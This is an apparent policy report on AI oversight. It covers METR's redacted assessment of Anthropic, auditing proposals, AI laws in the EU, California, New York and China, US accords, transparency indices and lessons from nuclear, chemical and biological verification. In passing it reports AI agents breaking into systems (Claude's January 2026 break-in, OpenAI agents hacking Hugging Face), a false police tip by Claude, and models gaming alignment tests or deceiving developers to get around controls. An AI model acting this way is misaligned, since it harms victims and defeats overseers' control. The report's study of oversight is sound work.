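Readers outside Anthropic can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the project, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the missing material. The published version lists the kinds of evidence removed, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

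Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was measuring. McCandlish also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

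This problem affects any transparency about algorithms, because the evidence that best explains why progress is speeding up may also show how to speed it up. But the argument is stronger for some redactions than for others. A description of a new training method could help a rival, whereas a single score for each model reveals much less. OpenAI judged that the public benefit of publishing its losses outweighed the help they gave competitors.

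The six evaluators now at Anthropic have stronger formal rights because the company can redact only within narrow categories, but it is too early to say how much difference this will make. If "commercially sensitive" is one of those categories, a future report on the same subject could lose much of the same evidence.

### Relying on METR's judgement

Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge how likely METR would be to reach this conclusion if it were false. Some facts count in METR's favour. It took no payment from Anthropic, contradicted the company's public report, and had criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, poorly designed staff survey. According to thezvi, METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration,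 so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

There are also reasons for caution. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. It is hard to guess which way any bias would run, because Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast would alarm some readers and attract others.

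A more basic difficulty is that honest experts may read the same evidence differently. METR writes that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a personal capacity before the assessment came out, argues that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass it. If outside researchers can't see the evidence, they can't find the mistakes in a new method or improve it.

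The public can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, since the published scores, the company's estimates and METR's judgement all support this. The size of the acceleration and the share due to AI are much less certain. A rule that took effect when research reached twice its former speed would be very hard to apply when the estimate could be 1.3 times or 3 times, and the company with the most to lose from the rule would hold most of the data.

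### What auditing standards would add

A second team could reduce this dependence on METR by analysing the same confidential data without seeing METR's answer. If both teams arrived at about two, the public would have more reason to believe that figure, even with the evidence still hidden. No rule requires Anthropic to allow a second analysis.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which has contributors from many organisations, including METR, discusses standards for such checks. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a company's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally, and auditors would see training processes, compute allocation and records of decisions.

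Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they consider the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They recommend the second level, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements, as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

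Several of their recommendations address problems that arose at Anthropic. Standard terms of engagement could make it harder for a company to drop an awkward question midway, as Anthropic did with the division of its compute. Waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit would reduce conflicts of interest. Auditors could also give a full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, so that at least one reader outside management would see the evidence, while the public got a redacted version. thezvi suggests the blunter approach of having Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

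Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. A similar body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an evaluator that was too lenient with a client would risk more than its reputation. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the conditions they were based on change. If METR's estimate for October 2026 is right, a year-old audit would now be as outdated as a two-year-old one used to be.

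Audits work best on claims with a definite answer, such as how much compute went to safety research in a given week, whether a monitor covered every agent, or what loss a base model reached on a secret test. Cotra's objection still applies to the most important claim, that a model is safe to build or use. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its safety tests and reported the results honestly, but if nobody knows whether the tests detect the danger, an unsafe model could still pass the audit.

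## Laws and agreements that require records, and evidence of compliance

METR saw Anthropic's internal data with Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic decided what to redact. A law can let a government demand records without the company's consent. The European Union, California and China already have such laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ in which records they cover and what officials may do after reading them.

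### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of duties for particular uses of AI and another for the underlying models. A system is high-risk if people use it for decisions in areas such as hiring, education or border control. General-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and the strictest rules for them normally apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

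The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out.

The deadline for marking AI-generated content moved much less. New systems have had to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and systems already on sale by then had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). This may be why Anthropic had extended its text watermark to some older Claude models by November. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that the extra time does not cover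 other transparency duties, such as disclosing that a video is a deepfake.

| Duty | Who has it | Who gets the record | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log a high-risk system's activity automatically | Supplier and business user | Authorities, on request | Keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Register a stand-alone high-risk system | Supplier | An EU database, mostly public | Before sale | 2 December 2027 |
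| Monitor a high-risk system after sale and report serious incidents | Supplier | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | In practice, the same dates as logging |
| Mark AI-generated content | Supplier | Anyone with a suitable detector | When the system produces it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Document a general-purpose model | Developer | AI Office on request; the public gets a summary of the training data | Before release | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
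| Evaluate the most powerful models and report serious incidents | Developer | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |

The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep logs. Anthropic took at least seven months to find and disclose Claude's break-in of January 2026, so a company that kept logs for only six months might already have deleted the ones it needed.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the rules for general-purpose models. The code also sets deadlines for reports that the rules require "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

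The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the Omnibus gave it a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, or to restrict its sale in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

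These powers are strong, but they mainly concern models on the European market. They probably would not apply to a company in San Francisco that used a model only to help build its successor.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

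The larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. In their reports, large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public disclosure with the EU's system, in which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. The European authority can also ask for more information.

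California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This is one of the few legal duties that cover models before release, although developers write the summaries themselves.

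California's law defines an incident narrowly. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) lists categories that include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside testing and significantly raises catastrophic risk.

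OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test but physically hurt nobody. The law did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It almost certainly would not have covered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police either. The most informative incidents of 2026 therefore became public because the companies or their victims chose to disclose them.

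OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while a model is still being trained or evaluated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for new legislation, which include continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

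The compute threshold leaves another gap, because a developer could apparently release a very capable model with no legal duty to publish a report on it. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less compute to train than the threshold. Outsiders can't be sure which models fall below it, because the law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover many more models.

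California can fine a developer for breaking SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model. A stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned some releases and created a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). It would also have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a covered model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

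SB 53 also gives the state no systematic way to check that developers keep their published commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

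The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. As in California, the final law kept the reporting requirements but not the power to stop a release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds that, in the US states it studied, the strictest bills failed while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Illinois has gone a little further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Both steps could help with the verification that SB 53 lacks.

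### China's labels and filings

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese AI services have had to put a visible label on generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social platforms must check files for the hidden label and warn users when they find one. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the service must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

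Companies also file information about their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion must file within ten working days of launch and include an assessment of the algorithm's security. Generative AI services that could have similar influence must also pass a security assessment, which companies in practice complete before launch.

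China's regulator can order a service to suspend operation and can keep a new one from opening by withholding approval. This gives China a working checkpoint before public release, which neither California nor New York has. But its generative AI rules exempt research and development that does not serve the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model and use it internally without passing the checkpoint. The assessments also deal largely with political content, which has little to do with whether a model might escape its developer's control.

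### The June order on pre-release review

The US federal government has no comparable licensing law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a government review of frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the government has 30 days to review each system, according to Newsday. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May, partly because of worries that it would slow US companies in their competition with China.

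The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates sent a coalition letter asking the president to publish it. They argued that the government should develop the framework openly. Without the published framework, the public can't tell which tests officials run or what result would lead them to object.

Officials can still slow a company that has made no prior agreement. They did so that summer with GPT-5.6 and, using export law, with two Claude models.

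### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

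The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company commits to four controls:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works and fix any problems.
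3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The first control covers training as well as release, which most of the laws do poorly. If OpenAI had followed all four controls in June, the alert about its package service might have reached someone with the authority to stop the run.

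However, none of the four controls sends reports outside the company, whether to a government, a victim or the public, and none has a deadline. They also don't specify what a company must do if it can't fix a problem, so a board could read an alarming audit and let training continue. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement also names no common auditor or single testing method. By contrast, METR's contract with Anthropic, despite its redactions, lets METR publish.

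The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the controls into law. For now, Trump calls the agreement "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as inviting the companies to police themselves.

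### The Paris Call

The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

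Shared alerts could still be useful. An alert from OpenAI or Hugging Face, for example, could have led the two companies to compare their records sooner. A hotline between the US and Chinese governments could do the same for an incident that crossed their borders. But each government would decide what to report, and a call would give neither side the right to inspect anything.

### Scores for disclosure

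Two research projects have scored what AI companies tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six.

The average score was about 41 out of 100:

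| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM's customers are mainly other businesses, and all the companies closest to the frontier scored far lower. Companies disclosed least about training data, how people use the models and with what effect, and training compute, which most legal thresholds rely on.

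The average had been 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be artificial, because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies that disclose little. But some companies also disclosed less than before. Even AI21 Labs, which was among the top scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

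Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. This is weak evidence that the code raised scores, since more open companies may be more willing to sign, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules behind it.

Agents are even less well documented. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information on each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing for 17 per cent of all entries (227 of 1,350) and 56 per cent of the entries on safety (135 of 240). Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations specific to the agent rather than the model it runs on.

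The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents. The index covers only public information, so a company with an empty entry may have done testing it didn't publish. But without that information, a customer choosing between two agents often can't compare their safety. Most of the agents also didn't tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. The index stopped at the end of 2025, before the EU's disclosure rules began to apply, so the next edition could help show whether those rules have worked.

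### Publishing a plan and following it

A high transparency score means that a company has published a lot, but it doesn't measure whether the company keeps its promises. To check that, someone first has to know what the company promised.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how companies change their safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

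Eight of the revisions came with an explanation, and together they made 392 important changes. For 118 of these (30 per cent), the explanation gave no hint of the change. For another 134 (34 per cent), it mentioned only the general subject or otherwise left out the substance. Someone who read only the explanations would therefore have missed what happened to nearly two-thirds of the changed commitments. The other four revisions, all by xAI, had no explanation.

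Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies' explanations failed to identify 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's framework used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerously fast AI research. The later version refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". This makes it harder to tell when a company has reached the threshold, whereas the earlier wording would have been easy to compare with METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic.

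Language models did most of the coding in this study, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Other models that coded a sample differed fairly often on whether an explanation was partial or complete. Their coding changed the main figures by only a few points, though, so the general result is probably sound.

SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no drop in unexplained changes after the law took effect (60 per cent before and 67 per cent after), though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. A company can justify a revision without listing what it changed, so Zhu proposes requiring a list of every important change. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic already published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for its largest.

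People reading the same text can disagree about whether a company followed it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. Nolan (2026) covers both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

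OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for the ability in question and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The public could see that OpenAI had published a framework and a safety report, but the dispute depended on evidence held inside the company. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A regulator that had to approve the release would have had to settle the question first.

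Smaller developers often mention compliance with the AI Act without explaining how they comply. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 English-language pages for models and other AI projects on Hugging Face that mention the Act. On 1,128 of them (81 per cent), the mention was mostly a short statement about compliance or who is responsible for it, with no account of how anyone had complied. Some of these developers may have published the right documents without naming the Act, so more of them may comply than these pages show.

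There is less evidence on incident reports. California won't publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027 at the earliest, so the public can't yet tell whether developers have reported any incidents under SB 53, let alone all of them.

### Powers to see and powers to stop

None of these regimes explicitly lets an authority halt a training run because the model might be dangerous. The strongest powers begin at or near public release.

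| Regime | What the authority can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documents, serious incidents, and the model itself for testing | Sale of the model in the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Logs, registrations and serious incidents | Sale or use of the system in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports, some incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing; it can seek fines |
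| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published frameworks and incidents within 72 hours | No release on grounds of danger; it can seek fines |
| China's filing and labelling rules | Algorithm filings, security assessments and labels | Launch or operation of a public service |
| US order of June 2026 | Models that developers volunteer, for 30 days | Nothing under the order itself; export law can block foreign access |
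| White House Accord | Nothing; reports go to the company's board | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Alerts that signatories choose to share | Nothing |

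## Verification and moratoria in earlier technologies

No law yet explicitly provides a power to halt AI training, so nobody knows how well such a power would work. People on both sides of the debate therefore look to cases in which governments or scientists halted or limited dangerous nuclear, chemical or biological work.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. The American and British leaders first wanted to know whether anyone could detect a secret test (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). They and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to hold a conference of scientists in Geneva that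 summer.

The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. All three hurried through more tests in September and October before treaty talks opened on the 31st.

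The prospect of monitoring had made the halt politically possible, but the three powers never agreed on who would run the monitoring posts, so each government had to rely on its own instruments and spies. By 1961, some in Washington worried that the Soviet Union was secretly testing, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

The Soviet Union left the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, that it was resuming tests. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Better monitoring would not have prevented the Soviet withdrawal, because the Soviet government was no longer trying to look compliant.

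### Three inspections or seven

During the halt, negotiators argued largely about earthquakes, because seismographs could not always distinguish them from small underground explosions. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It originally asked for 20 visits a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the tremors it expected to be unable to identify. By early 1963 it was asking for seven, while Khrushchev offered three.

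The American figure implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, they would have these chances of visiting the site of a secret test:

| Visits a year | If one of the 100 tremors is a test | If ten of them are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Intelligence would have helped the inspectors choose sites better than this, though they might also have visited the right place and found nothing. The arithmetic doesn't show that seven visits are enough and three are too few. That depends on how many secret tests a country could tolerate and how much the other side fears getting caught. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. Eisenhower's second secretary of state, Christian Herter, would have settled for an imperfect system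 that discouraged cheating, but conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one.

Khrushchev called the inspections a cover for spying. He later admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

Secrecy also distorted the technical evidence. In January 1959 US officials announced that new data made underground tests much harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet negotiators disputed this, and they were right. A US Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but it kept its work so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. METR's redacted findings at Anthropic carry a similar risk that mistakes will go unnoticed.

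In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where they thought their existing systems could detect violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They left out underground tests because they could not monitor them well enough.

Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout. But they kept developing weapons through underground tests. France and China never signed the treaty and held more than 70 atmospheric tests between them.

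Detection has since improved greatly. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the treaty's sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Better instruments removed most of the technical objection to a full ban, but political objections remain. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

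### Counting missile silos from space

SALT I, a pair of agreements signed in 1972, set the first limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union again rejected inspections because it feared spying, so each country checked the other by "national technical means", mainly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

One of the agreements froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Satellites made this limit possible because they could verify it without inspectors on the ground. Silos suited this kind of verification because they are large, can't move and take a long time to build.

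But a satellite couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. The United States could have put three on each of its 1,054 missiles, for a total of 3,162 warheads in silos, without breaking the freeze. Poor visibility was only one reason for this gap. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, explains that the higher Soviet ceiling on missiles balanced the American lead in multiple-warhead technology.

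Later treaties allowed much closer inspection. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Under New START, a treaty signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones, and suggests building an incomplete system for AI early so that governments can expand it when they have the political will.

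### Sites that nobody declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. Governments declare their material and where they keep it, and inspectors verify these declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Baker finds no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards.

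Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all wanted a bomb and built secret facilities while under standard IAEA safeguards, and the inspections failed to reveal them. After Iraq came close to making a weapon, the agency negotiated wider rights to visit undeclared sites, though it still learns about most of them from national intelligence agencies. The stronger system has had no known major failure, but very few countries have tested it by trying to cheat.

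The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extends routine checks to private industry. Each member declares its relevant chemicals and plants every year. Britain compiles its declarations from information that companies, universities and government bodies supply, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit declared sites. Members have declared 97 former weapons factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

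Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site in another member country. The inspected country gets as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, as IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains.

The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is, on paper, one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty, but no country had used it by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members asked for less formal missions instead, in Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that countries tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected country has a powerful ally. They propose that an AI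 treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitoring finds an anomaly, so that no government has to make the accusation.

Syria shows what declarations and inspections can and can't achieve without a cooperative government. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, but they couldn't force the government to fill them. A new government declared another production facility, two storage sites and hidden munitions only in June 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

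Cooperation hasn't solved everything either. In January 2026 inspectors went to a Syrian base to examine 75 cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked the authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but when they arrived, Syrian officials said that the cylinders were gone and that they didn't know where. The next day the authorities said that the cylinders had left the base a month earlier and had reportedly been destroyed in a scrapyard (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

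### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. No inspectors checked compliance, but few laboratories had mastered the technique, the scientists knew one another, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results.

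About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the experiments could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

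The United States government began the second pause in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, a kind of gain-of-function research. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Officials could monitor compliance through grant applications and progress reports, but they could not monitor privately funded or foreign laboratories this way.

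An advisory board studied the risks and benefits during the pause. In December 2017 the government lifted it and began to review risky projects one by one before funding them. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause.

Both pauses allowed time to design safety rules and ways to apply them. They covered only a short list of experiments, and the people who called them started work early on a replacement. A pause in US government funding would do little to stop frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of it. The nearest equivalent to a research funder would probably be a chip manufacturer or cloud company, which can refuse to supply a developer.

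The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a far broader ban, covering an entire class of weapons, but its monitoring is much weaker because it has no standing inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme until the early 1990s. Weak monitoring narrowed the ban agreed in 1963, but governments sometimes accept a broad ban despite the risk of cheating.

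Verification is difficult partly because biological equipment has many uses. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley discusses, point out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Disputes over commercial secrets and export controls also helped defeat a plan for inspections.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases can't give a success rate for moratoria or monitoring. People cite them because they are famous and well documented, and a different selection could make either approach look better. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a broader database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but a list of treaties leaves out negotiations that failed because the parties couldn't agree on monitoring, and no list can include violations that remain secret.

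Like a missile silo, a large data centre can't move, and outsiders can often spot its power and cooling equipment. But a silo has only one purpose, so counting silos was enough to check the limit in SALT I. AI chips can switch between training and ordinary use, so counting them shows only what their owner could do.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. The contrast is a little too sharp, because the chemical weapons treaty also covers ordinary substances such as chlorine, which purifies drinking water but which Syrian government forces used as a weapon. The treaty forbids using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people, whatever its normal purpose. The difference in evidence is a better contrast, because chemical inspectors can take a sample and look for residues, while a training run leaves mostly digital records, which its owner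 may control.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related objection that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for an agreement based on what models can do, but less so for one based on computing power, which inspectors could measure physically.

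The analogy is weakest for copying. A country that wants a second warhead has to build it, and inspectors can watch it destroy the first. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a few storage drives, and the owner can't prove that no copy remains. Inspectors would therefore need to detect a forbidden training run before it finished. Daley warns that if they find out after someone has trained and copied the model, they will know what happened but too late to prevent it.

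The IAEA tries to inspect often enough to catch diverted nuclear material before anyone could make it into a weapon, which means every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. An AI training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so even monthly inspections could come too late.

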